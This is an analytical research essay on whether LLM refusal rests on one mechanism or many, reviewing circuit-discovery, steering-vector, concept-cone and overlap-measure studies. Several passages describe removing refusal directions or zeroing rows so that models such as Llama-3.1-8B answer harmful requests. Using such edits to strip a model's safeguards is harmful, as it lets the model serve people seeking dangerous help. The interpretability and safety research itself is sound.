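They also split IOI into its two versions and found sparse circuits for each that worked well without the three connections. But the split makes the task much easier. The answer is always the first name in one version and always the second in the other, so a circuit no longer has to detect which name occurs twice. The result shows that neither version needs the core, but it doesn't show that the whole task has no core.

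### Do the circuits exploit the ablation?

A circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may not be one the model normally uses. Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backup parts that take over only when something breaks, but their own figures give reason to doubt this.

With circuit A removed, the otherwise intact model scores 46% on the task, slightly below guessing, even though it keeps 93% of circuit B's connections and nearly everything else. If B were an independent mechanism that didn't need the connections it shares with A, the model should still do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to B, or B works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Neither possibility fits the idea of two complete mechanisms working in parallel.

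The three-connection circuit is an even clearer case. It includes a connection to its attention head's values but none to its queries or keys. With everything else set to zero, the head can't attend selectively, so it averages over all the words. It probably produces the right answer by lowering the score of every name it attends to, which lowers the repeated (wrong) name more. The intact head receives queries and keys and can attend selectively. The small circuit is therefore one way to get the right answer from the model's weights, but it may not be the way the intact model gets it.

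The choice of ablation also affects how much circuits vary. When ACDC replaced removed connections with values from other prompts, 29% of the connections that appeared in any run appeared in every run. When it replaced them with zeros, only 4% did, and the circuits were about six times larger. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from the artificial conditions of the test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that an exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues found explanations even for networks with random weights. If a method can explain a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network is weak evidence of a real mechanism. This undermines confidence in any single explanation, but it also means that finding many explanations doesn't show that the network has many mechanisms.

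The objections still allow a more modest version of the view, which is that current criteria often accept several circuits or algorithms and so can't show that any one of them is the mechanism. The evidence doesn't establish that models contain many independent mechanisms for each task, or that the alternatives are always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices behind a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

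The modest version also casts doubt on the best evidence for a single refusal mechanism, the refusal direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that adding a perpendicular component to a direction that steers a model's behaviour barely changed the direction's effect. A direction that controls refusal may therefore be one of many with nearly the same effect. The paper adds that the direction can be unique under further assumptions, such as sparsity or agreement between layers.

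### Accept several explanations, add criteria, or judge by use

Chen and colleagues still regard circuits as meaningful, but recommend describing each as "one valid realisation among many". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers to report the whole class of explanations when the evidence fits more than one, rather than an arbitrary member of it. It also advises running the same analysis on randomised networks, about 20 of which are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

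Méloux and colleagues also discuss making the existing criteria stricter or requiring an explanation to satisfy several kinds of test. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes an additional criterion, a guarantee that a circuit stays the same under small changes to the examples used to find it. This would rule out circuits that depend on which names appear in the prompts, but it wouldn't help choose between the two small circuits in the XOR example, since both are stable.

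Adding criteria is also hard because the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The problem remains even if there is one true mechanism, since researchers would still need evidence to identify it.

The remaining option is to judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or control. This can favour one candidate even when nothing makes it the real mechanism. For example, someone choosing between the two hate edits to Llama-3.1-8B should use IG's if they want the smaller edit, or LRP's if they care more about arithmetic, which it damaged slightly less.

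## Third view: different parts serve one shared function

Two sets of rows can serve the same function in a model without sharing any members. If this is true of the LRP and IG rows, the two edits differ only in where they act, and the term "refusal mechanism" should refer to the function rather than the rows. On this view, there is still a single mechanism, but it does not consist of particular parts.

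### Many rows, one running total

The simplest example is a single MLP neuron. The model multiplies the neuron's gate and up values together, so zeroing either row switches the neuron off. Suppose one researcher zeroes a hundred gate rows and another zeroes the matching hundred up rows. Their edits have a Jaccard overlap of 0, but the two edited models give identical outputs on every prompt.

This exact equivalence can't explain most of the refusal result. LRP gives both rows of a pair the same relevance, so it tends to select both. If IG selected either row of the same neuron, the two methods would then share at least one row.

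Different sets of parameters might install the same behaviour without having identical effects, because every block adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, and the model complies with a request when the first is above 3. An early neuron adds (2, 1) and a late neuron adds (2, −1), for a total of (4, 0), so the model complies. Deleting either neuron makes the model refuse, because the first number drops to 2. The second number becomes −1 if the early neuron is deleted and 1 if the late one is, but it doesn't affect the decision.

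This fits what Eswar and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B, where LRP favoured late rows and IG favoured early ones. But similar refusal rates are weak evidence of a shared function. One edit could strengthen the model's signal that a request is harmful while the other weakens its tendency to open with "Sure", and a count of refusals would not distinguish them. Swapping parts or activations and checking whether the behaviour survives gives better evidence.

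### Circuits that only look specialised

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an experiment of this kind on a task much simpler than refusal. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and then has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

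The models' circuits for rare and common words differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute. The researchers call this *phantom specialisation*. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard overlaps of 0.385 and 0.366 respectively in the largest model.

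The researchers tested for functional equivalence in several ways, first by running each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the largest model, circuits scored 88% on average on their own band and 86% on the others. However, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

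Repeated runs on the same band give a cleaner comparison. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet in every model, circuits did about as well on another run's test prompts as on their own, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

A further measure, transfer efficiency, starts from the core of connections that all five conditions share. The researchers added one band's other connections to this core and measured how much accuracy rose:

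transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands ÷ gain on the band's own prompts

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band's own prompts and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency in the other models ranged from 81% to 96%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the added connections probably included some shared by several bands, which would naturally help on several bands. The paper describes the added connections as ones that appeared in a single condition, but it also reports that such connections contribute almost nothing, and in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit.

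An interchange test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the circuits. The researchers took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from one band. But the swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the stream may contain little more than the answer. The swap is therefore weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer.

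The researchers also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.21, against 0.79 for the same rule, and transfer efficiency between the rules was about zero (−0.06). So although the method found high transfer between frequency bands, it does not find it in every comparison.

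The scoring rule also affects the result. In the largest model, the shared core scored 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept every output of its components instead of only the selected connections. Such a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and so make two different circuits look equivalent.

These experiments show that structural differences between circuits can be functionally unimportant, but they only partly resemble the refusal case. The average overlap between bands was 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, far above the 0.03 to 0.06 for LRP and IG. The circuits also all came from one selection method, ACDC. The comparison most like LRP against IG came when the researchers tried a second method, EAP-IG, on the largest model. Its circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.28 with ACDC's and did not do the same job. At the same size, they scored 2%, against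 88% for ACDC's, and they had to be five times larger to reach 60%.

### Different steering vectors, one route

Evidence about refusal itself comes from steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three ways of finding a vector that controls refusal:

- Difference in means subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.
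- Next-token prediction trains the vector to make example responses more likely.
- Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they show the desired behaviour.

They applied all three at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and did the same in Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors were not very alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

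For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for the connections that carry its effect from the steered layer to the output. They ran the model on the same text with and without steering, and used a variant of IG to estimate how much each connection contributed to changing the next token. They then built a circuit from the top-ranked connections and reset all other connections to their unsteered values.

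A circuit's faithfulness is the share of steering's full effect that it produces alone. The researchers measured this effect as the shift in the logit gap between the steered model's top token and the unsteered model's top token. They counted a circuit as faithful if it scored at least 0.85. For the difference-in-means vector, reaching that score took about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama. Steering through the remaining connections alone had almost no effect.

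The circuits for the three vectors shared about 90% or more of their connections. Cheng and colleagues divide the number of shared connections by the number in the smaller circuit, which gives a higher figure than Jaccard overlap. For two circuits of equal size, 90% on their measure is a Jaccard overlap of 82%.

They also swapped the circuits, steering with one vector but letting it act only through the circuit they had found for another vector. Faithfulness stayed high in every combination, while random circuits twice as large scored below 0.1. The three vectors therefore work through nearly the same parts of the model, even though they are rather different.

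Two further results help explain this. Freezing every attention pattern at its unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.8%, so the vectors mainly change the information that attention heads pass on rather than where the heads attend. Cheng and colleagues could also zero up to 85–96% of a vector's entries and keep most of its effect, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across the three methods.

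This result is the reverse of the row experiment, where different parts produced similar behaviour. It supports the third view by showing that very different changes to the residual stream can affect the output through the same route. Deleting rows also changes the stream, so the LRP and IG edits might converge in the same way. But all three vectors entered at the same layer, whereas the two edits to Llama-3.1-8B act largely at different depths, and a late edit can affect only the part of the route that comes after it.

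### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for hate speech and incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.42, and those for incomplete requests and harmless lookalikes were almost perpendicular (−0.06).

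The researchers then steered Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B along each direction. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unsteered model refused half of each kind. With nearly every direction, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with much the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals that stressed it wasn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. The researchers conclude that all these directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

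Some of this similarity probably comes from how strongly the directions were applied. At high strength, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. Any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will have similar results.

The exceptions also suggest that the directions aren't fully interchangeable. Several directions for non-safety categories took effect more gradually, and removing them from Gemma left refusal rates of about 30% to 50%. Llama-3.1-8B responded poorly when the researchers removed a safety direction, and they attribute this to redundant paths.

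An informal experiment posted to a forum in 2026 had more success with the same Llama model. After the layer-12 direction was removed from every layer, the model refused only 3 of 100 harmful requests, by a crude keyword count. It also refused 3 when each layer's own direction was removed instead, and 2 when this was done at every layer except layer 12. No single layer's direction seems indispensable. This is only weak evidence of redundancy, though, because the residual stream carries whatever layer 12 adds forward to layer 13, where the ablation can still remove it.

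### How many dimensions does refusal have?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms. They used gradient descent to search for directions that make the model refuse harmless requests when added. Removing such a direction should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

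They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone has perpendicular basis directions b₁ to b_N, and contains every mixture of them with non-negative weights, other than zero itself:

r = λ₁·b₁ + λ₂·b₂ + … + λ_N·b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

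Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. The researchers found a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and s meet it if removing either one leaves the activations just as closely aligned with the other, at every layer considered:

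cos(x, r) = cos(x after removing s, r)

cos(x, s) = cos(x after removing r, s)

Here x is the residual stream at a given layer, and the removal applies to all earlier layers as well.

They trained directions to meet this condition approximately and found several, each of which weakened refusal more than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues take this to confirm that several mechanisms drive refusal. Eswar and colleagues write that this structure predicts their result, since with many independent directions, many separate sets of rows could each suffice.

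But a model that makes its decision from a single quantity can also have a concept cone. Suppose a model refuses when two numbers in its residual stream add up to more than 4, and a harmful request sets them to (3, 3). The sum is 6, so the model refuses. Removing either number leaves a sum of 3, and the model complies. Removing any non-negative combination of the two corresponding directions also leaves a sum of 3 or less, and adding any such combination raises the sum. The two directions therefore form a two-dimensional cone, although the model makes only one comparison.

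They can also come very close to representational independence, since removing one number leaves the other unchanged. The cosine changes slightly because the whole vector gets shorter, but this change would be tiny in a stream of thousands of numbers.

The same toy model would account for the other findings. With more dimensions, each direction carries a smaller share of the sum, so removing one has less effect. Removing several has more effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that trying a few different directions from a cone got more harmful requests answered than trying one direction the same number of times with random sampling. The toy model fits this too, because if the stream is (5, 1), removing the first number ends the refusal and removing the second doesn't.

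Cones and independent directions are compatible with a single shared function, so they count against a single refusal direction more than against the third view. This does not show that real models add up one total in this way. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their directions on the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

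### Comparing the edits in the residual stream

Eswar and colleagues did not compare how the two edits change the residual stream, where a shared function should be visible. The comparison would take fairly little work, because it needs only the edited models and the existing prompts.

For a prompt x, let h(x) be the intact model's residual stream after a given block, at the last position of the prompt. Let h_LRP(x) and h_IG(x) be the same vector in the two edited models. The changes that the edits make are

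d_LRP(x) = h_LRP(x) − h(x)

d_IG(x) = h_IG(x) − h(x)

The first step is to measure the cosine similarity between these changes separately for each prompt, because two edits can have the same average effect while acting on different prompts.

The second step is to reverse one edit's change inside the other edited model. A researcher would subtract d_LRP(x) from the stream of the IG-edited model, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the model again answers requests that the intact model answered. The researcher should then repeat the test by subtracting d_IG(x) from the stream of the LRP-edited model.

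The two-neuron example shows why the second step matters more. Deleting the early neuron changes the stream by (−2, −1), and deleting the late one changes it by (−2, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two changes is only 0.6. But subtracting the first change from the stream of the model without the late neuron gives (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2), and the model complies again because the first number is back above 3. A low similarity therefore wouldn't rule out a shared function. The steering vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied had similarities as low as 0.10 and still worked through nearly the same circuits.

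The result would depend on the layer chosen. Any two models about to write "I can't" may have similar residual streams just before the output, even if they arrived at the refusal through different computations. The LRP edit to Llama-3.1-8B will have changed little in the early layers, because few of LRP's top rows are there. Qwen3-8B would be a better model to test because both methods favour its early layers, so a researcher could compare the changes throughout the second half of the network.

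The test would also need controls. Both edits damage arithmetic, and this shared damage could make their changes look alike, so subtracting each edit's change on the matching ordinary prompt would help. For the reversal, the 11-category result suggests that pushing hard enough against almost any refusal direction might make a model comply. The researcher should therefore compare d_LRP(x) with a general refusal direction scaled to the same length, and with the LRP edit's change on a different prompt. The researcher should also check that the model returns to something like its original answer, and doesn't merely stop refusing.

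If d_LRP(x) reversed the IG edit much better than these controls did, that would be strong evidence that the two sets of rows serve one function. If a general refusal direction worked equally well, the edits might share only the last step before a refusal. A failed reversal would be harder to interpret, because the edits might produce refusal in different ways, or the subtraction might put the model into a state that later layers can't use.

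## How to measure overlap, and what a low figure shows

The claim that refusal occupies a redundant subspace depends heavily on one number, the Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6% between LRP's top rows and IG's. To interpret it, we need to know how much two random sets of the same size would overlap, and how much each method's top rows would change with new prompts. Eswar and colleagues report the random overlap for their 1% sets, but not the change across prompts.

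### Four measures of agreement

Two common measures look only at which rows belong to each set:

Jaccard overlap = rows in both sets ÷ rows in either set

overlap coefficient = rows in both sets ÷ rows in the smaller set

Suppose one set has 100 rows, the other has 20, and all 20 are also in the larger set. The Jaccard overlap is 0.2, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone that one set contains the other. The overlap coefficient is 1, the same as for two identical sets, although 80 rows are only in the larger set. Neither measure accounts for near misses. If one method ranks a row first and the other ranks it just below the cutoff, the row affects both measures exactly as it would if the second method had ranked it last.

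Rank correlation compares the complete rankings instead. Spearman's version, for N rows without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² ÷ (N × (N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a row's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. Every row counts equally, so the few rows that an edit would zero barely affect the result. Take 100 rows, and let the second method swap the block ranked 1 to 10 with the block ranked 11 to 20. The correlation is 0.988, although the two top tens have no rows in common.

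Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. If A_d is the share of the top d rows that the two rankings have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The researcher chooses p, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far down the lists RBO effectively compares rows. The average depth is 1 ÷ (1 − p), so p = 0.9 puts most of the weight on roughly the first ten rows. In the swapped example, RBO is 0.25 with p = 0.9 and below 0.001 with p = 0.5. An average depth of about 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows would require a p of about 0.99993.

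None of these measures reflects what the rows do. Two sets can have the same effect even if they share no rows, and a vital row that appears in only one of two nearly identical sets can make their effects differ.

Researchers have also used agreement to rate the methods themselves. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Fan and colleagues compared six ways of scoring neurons. Their two measures, AvgOverlap and NeuronVote, were inspired by voting theory and rate each method by how compatible its list of important neurons is with the other methods' lists.

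A method that disagrees with most of the others can still work better than they do. In Eswar and colleagues' rankings of Llama-3.1-8B's rows, magnitude, Wanda and mean activation correlate at 0.71 to 0.88 with one another and at −0.30 to −0.58 with LRP and IG. Each method's average correlation with the other four is highest for those three (0.15 to 0.20) and lowest for IG (−0.18). Yet IG was the best of the five at finding rows that this model can do without.

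High overlap doesn't show that the selected parts matter, either. Yu and colleagues looked for important neurons in two ways, directly and through the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and the two groups overlapped heavily. But on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, silencing the top 100 neurons left about 95% or more of the predictions unchanged in all three models.

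### Counting the shared hate rows

If we independently draw two random sets of n rows from the same N, each row in the first set has probability n/N of being in the second. The expected number of shared rows is therefore n²/N.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows, so a 1% set has 13,763. Two random sets of that size would share about 138 rows, which is 1% of each set. For the hate domain, Eswar and colleagues report a Jaccard overlap of 0.059 between LRP and IG. To turn this into a count for two sets of equal size, we can rearrange the definition:

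shared rows = 2 × n × J ÷ (1 + J) = 2 × 13,763 × 0.059 ÷ 1.059 ≈ 1,530

The two methods therefore share about 1,530 rows, or 11% of each set. This is 11 times the overlap expected by chance, and two random draws would almost never share more than about 180 rows.

Eswar and colleagues report a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%, which means that out of every 100 rows LRP selected, IG also selected between 6 and 11, depending on the model and domain. The Jaccard figure is lower because it divides the number of shared rows by the number of rows in either set, which is nearly twice the size of one set when few rows coincide. Their explanation that "only 3-6 out of every 100 top-ranked rows are shared" is therefore misleading. It understates the agreement by about half, although the two sets are still mostly different.

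The chance level of 138 assumes that every row is equally likely to appear in a set. LRP and IG favour different depths in this model, which should reduce their overlap. If we divide the layers into thirds and use the shares that Eswar and colleagues report for each method's top hate rows, the overlap expected by chance falls slightly, to about 128. With those shares, the methods could still have up to 69% of their rows in common. The difference in depth therefore explains only part of the low overlap, and the methods must also select different rows within the same third of the network.

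### Larger sets overlap more

If each set contains a fraction q of all rows, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is q ÷ (2 − q). It is 0.5% for 1% sets but 17.6% for 30% sets, so overlaps at different set sizes can't be compared directly.

| Rows in each set | Jaccard overlap by chance | LRP and IG on Llama-3.1-8B | What the rows were ranked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.1–5.9% | Refusal, five domains |
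| 10% | 5.3% | at least 35% | Ordinary text |
| 20% | 11.1% | at least 40% | Ordinary text |
| 30% | 17.6% | about 49% | Ordinary text |

*The 1% and 30% overlaps are from Eswar and colleagues. The 10% and 20% figures are lower bounds calculated from the share of the consensus selector's rows that were on both methods' lists.*

Dividing by the chance level doesn't solve the problem. At 30%, the methods share about 66% of each set, which is only 2.2 times the chance level, compared with 11 times for the hate rows. But sets that large could never exceed 3.3 times chance, whereas 1% sets could reach 100 times. A fairer correction asks how much of the possible improvement over chance the methods achieved:

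corrected agreement = (share in common − chance share) ÷ (1 − chance share)

This gives 10% for the hate rows and 51% for the 30% sets, so set size alone doesn't explain why the LRP and IG sets overlap so much less for refusal.

Some of the low overlap may come from how Eswar and colleagues scored the refusal rows. They subtracted each row's rank on ordinary prompts from its rank on risky ones. When two noisy numbers are close together, their difference can be mostly noise, even if each number is fairly reliable. LRP and IG might therefore give quite similar rankings of the rows that promote compliance on each kind of prompt, but different rankings of the contrast between them. Eswar and colleagues could check this by reporting the overlap before the subtraction.

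The actual hate edits also used different sets from the ones compared, zeroing 2% of rows for LRP (27,525) and 0.5% for IG (6,881). Even if LRP's set had contained every one of IG's rows, their Jaccard overlap would have been only 6,881 ÷ 27,525, or 0.25, so the overlap coefficient would be a better measure here. Its expected value for random sets of these sizes is 2%. The two edits also used different language penalties (λ = 0.5 for LRP and 0.8 for IG), so some of the difference between them may not be due to the attribution method.

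Eswar and colleagues don't report the overlap between the actual edits, but they plan to release all 70 edited models. A zeroed row is easy to spot in a model file, so anyone with the files could count the shared rows.

### Two rows, one hidden value

Two edits can also have the same effect with a row overlap of zero. Zeroing either the gate row or the up row of an MLP neuron switches it off, so one edit can zero the gate rows and the other the up rows of the same neurons.

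Overlap studies should therefore also count hidden units. Gerstner and Schütze treat the gate and up rows as the "reading weights" of a single neuron. A researcher can mark a hidden unit as silenced if a set contains its gate row, its up row or both, then compute the overlap between the sets of silenced units and count rows in the other matrices as before. Query and key rows raise a similar issue because the model multiplies their outputs together, but Llama's position encoding mixes those outputs in pairs, so the equivalence holds only between groups of rows.

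This blind spot can't account for all of the disagreement between LRP and IG, because LRP tends to select both rows of a unit, so if IG selects either one, the methods share it. It could still noticeably lower the measured overlap. About 78% of LRP's top 1% of rows for Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 10,680, are gate and up rows. If they come in pairs, they represent only 5,340 hidden units. Suppose IG selected as many gate and up rows as LRP but never both from one unit, and all 1,530 shared rows are of these two types. The methods would then silence 1,530 of the same hidden units, which is 29% of LRP's, and the Jaccard overlap would be 0.11 when counted by hidden unit instead of 0.06 when counted by row. Eswar and colleagues say the shared rows are concentrated in the gate and up matrices, but they don't count them by hidden unit.

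### How well does one method agree with itself?

An overlap of 11% between LRP and IG would be striking if LRP chose 80% of the same rows when run on new hate prompts. If LRP repeated only 12% of its rows, the overlap with IG would be unremarkable, because changing the method would alter the selection about as much as changing the prompts.

Eswar and colleagues chose their refusal rows from a single sample of 64 pairs of prompts per domain, so their results don't show how much each method's selection would vary between samples. In their rankings for ordinary text, this variation was substantial. When they switched the sample texts from Wikipedia to general web pages, the old and new selections of the least important 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows had a Jaccard overlap of 0.65 for LRP and 0.77 for IG. The overlap between LRP and IG on the same Wikipedia texts was about 0.49. For LRP, changing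 the text therefore made less difference than changing the method, but still a large one.

The closest thing to a baseline for refusal comes from Qwen3-8B, where LRP's hate and crime rows had an overlap of 0.445, compared with 0.049 between LRP's and IG's hate rows. New hate prompts should resemble the old ones more than crime prompts do, so the methods probably disagree on that model by much more than sampling would explain. However, the hate and crime prompts are rewrites of the same ordinary instructions, which may have raised the overlap between their rows. For Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues say only that the pattern across domains is similar but weaker.

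For a proper baseline, a researcher would need to run both methods on two separate samples of prompt pairs. They could then compare LRP across the two samples, IG across the two samples, and LRP on one sample with IG on the other. The prompts differ in all three comparisons, so any further drop in overlap in the third would come from the change of method.

Other studies suggest that such baselines can be surprisingly low. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled their data 100 times, repeated the search each time, and measured stability as the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits. Small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits.

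They found several causes. The effect of a component varies widely from one prompt to the next, even when researchers measure it exactly, and fast approximations add more noise. The final selection then magnifies small differences, because a component whose score drops from just above the cutoff to just below it leaves the circuit altogether.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced some of the instability to how researchers apply IG to internal components. The usual formula multiplies a component's total change by its average gradient along the path. Suppose the component rises from 0 to 10 in the first half of the path, while its gradient is 0, and then stays at 10 while its gradient is 1. The formula gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, although the component never changed while it could affect the output.

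Their alternative, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, and gives 0. To compare the two formulas, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, found a circuit from each, and averaged the overlaps between the circuits. Overlaps were higher with conductance than with the usual formula, or about the same. How similar a method's circuits are across samples therefore depends partly on details of the method that can be fixed.

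The wording of the prompts can matter even more. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb to match the subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Nearly disjoint sets can therefore arise even with one method, one model and one task. LRP and IG scored the same prompts, so wording can't directly explain why they disagree, but either method's rows for "hate" could depend on how those 64 pairs were phrased.

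Some methods produce similar selections when repeated. *NeST* (2026) used a simple classifier to pick out neurons related to safety, and compared the selections across training seeds and across two datasets of harmful requests. The average Jaccard overlap was 77% between seeds and 90% between datasets. The paper attributes the lower figure mainly to neurons that were near the cutoff or that duplicate others. These overlaps show that the procedure is repeatable, but Wanda and mean activation were also highly repeatable in the row experiments, and their selections were still poor.

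### Safety regions across ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) report the broadest check of this kind for safety in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. Several research groups have claimed to find a "safety region", a subset of a model's parameters that controls its safety behaviour. Developers could then freeze that region to keep the model safe while training it for other purposes. Li and colleagues argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever set of harmful requests researchers use to find it.

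Li and colleagues tested four published methods. The first scores individual weights, using either SNIP (the effect on the model's loss) or Wanda. SafeNeuron selects rows and columns of weight matrices, and NLSR selects weights in a small add-on that developers train while keeping the main model frozen. SafeLayer selects consecutive layers. For the first three methods, they used the original dataset and nine new samples from a public collection of harmful requests.

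| Method | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after removing general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

*Ranges over the models and settings that Li and colleagues tested.*

They could not reproduce SafeLayer's results. Its first stage, which shows that the middle layers begin to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, worked on every dataset. But the second stage, which is supposed to find exactly which layers matter, gave different answers depending on the data.

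The figures in the table are harder to interpret than ordinary Jaccard overlaps because Li and colleagues compared all ten regions at once. They divided the number of parts found in every region by the number found in at least one. A part missing from just one region is therefore excluded from the numerator, and every stray selection adds to the denominator.

Suppose that each of ten regions has 100 parts, of which 80 appear in all ten regions and 20 appear in no other. Any two regions have a Jaccard overlap of 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, but the ten-way overlap is 80 ÷ 280, or 0.29. SNIP had the same ten-way overlap on one Llama 2 model when it selected the top 1% of weights. That figure could also mean that all ten regions share as little as 31% of their parts, if the other parts recur in most of the regions. Either way, the overlap is far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% would have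 virtually no weights in common. Li and colleagues call these overlaps "low to moderate", which is fair compared with a perfect score of 1, but the methods do find many of the same parts each time.

The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the idea of a safety region. Li and colleagues used each method to find the parts that matter for ordinary requests, then removed those parts from every region. The overlap fell sharply, so much of it had come from parts the model needs for general purposes. What remained depended much more on the dataset. Eswar and colleagues also tried to remove general-purpose rows, by subtracting ranks and penalising rows important for language, so their method might be similarly unstable on new prompts.

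More varied data also reduced the overlap. When Li and colleagues used SafeNeuron on a Llama 3 model and added the original dataset last, it reduced the ten-way overlap by 23.7%. When they ended with one of the nine similar samples instead, the overlap fell by only 3.3%, which made the region look settled. In a further test, where each dataset covered a single type of harm, SNIP and Wanda regions were more alike when the requests were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but the relationship was weak for SafeNeuron (0.12 to 0.28).

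Li and colleagues conclude that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods can't identify it reliably. They don't dispute that edits to these regions can work, and they leave open how overlap relates to actual safety. Their study supplies the kind of baseline that the comparison of LRP and IG lacks, but it doesn't answer the same question, because they never compared the regions that different methods found in the same model.

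### Testing the shared rows

Two sets of parts can have a low overlap even when the few parts they share produce most of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for naming the right person that overlapped by 4%, yet the 11 connections common to all 20 of their circuits scored over 90% on the task by themselves. LRP and IG share about 1,530 of their top hate rows in Llama-3.1-8B, and those rows might also produce most of the behaviour.

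The test proposed earlier would help settle this. A researcher would zero the shared rows in one copy of the original model, LRP's other rows in a second copy, and IG's other rows in a third.

| Shared rows only | LRP's other rows | IG's other rows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rises | No rise | No rise | A common core produces the effect |
| No rise | Refusal rises | Refusal rises | Different rows produce the effect, with no common core |
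| Refusal rises | Refusal rises | Refusal rises | The core is sufficient, but so are other rows |
| No rise | No rise | No rise | The effect needs both kinds of row, or simply more rows |

If only one method's remaining rows raised refusal, the other method would have depended on the shared ones.

The shared rows make up 0.11% of the model, and the smallest edit that Eswar and colleagues tried was 0.5%. If editing only the shared rows fails, the reason might simply be that 1,530 rows are too few. A success would still need a control, because rows that both methods choose probably have unusually high scores. The researcher should compare them with 1,530 rows that LRP ranks just as highly but IG leaves out, and with a similar set from IG. The researcher should also identify the shared rows by hidden unit. Otherwise, LRP's remaining rows could include a unit's gate row while IG's include the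 matching up row, and both "separate" edits would silence the same unit.

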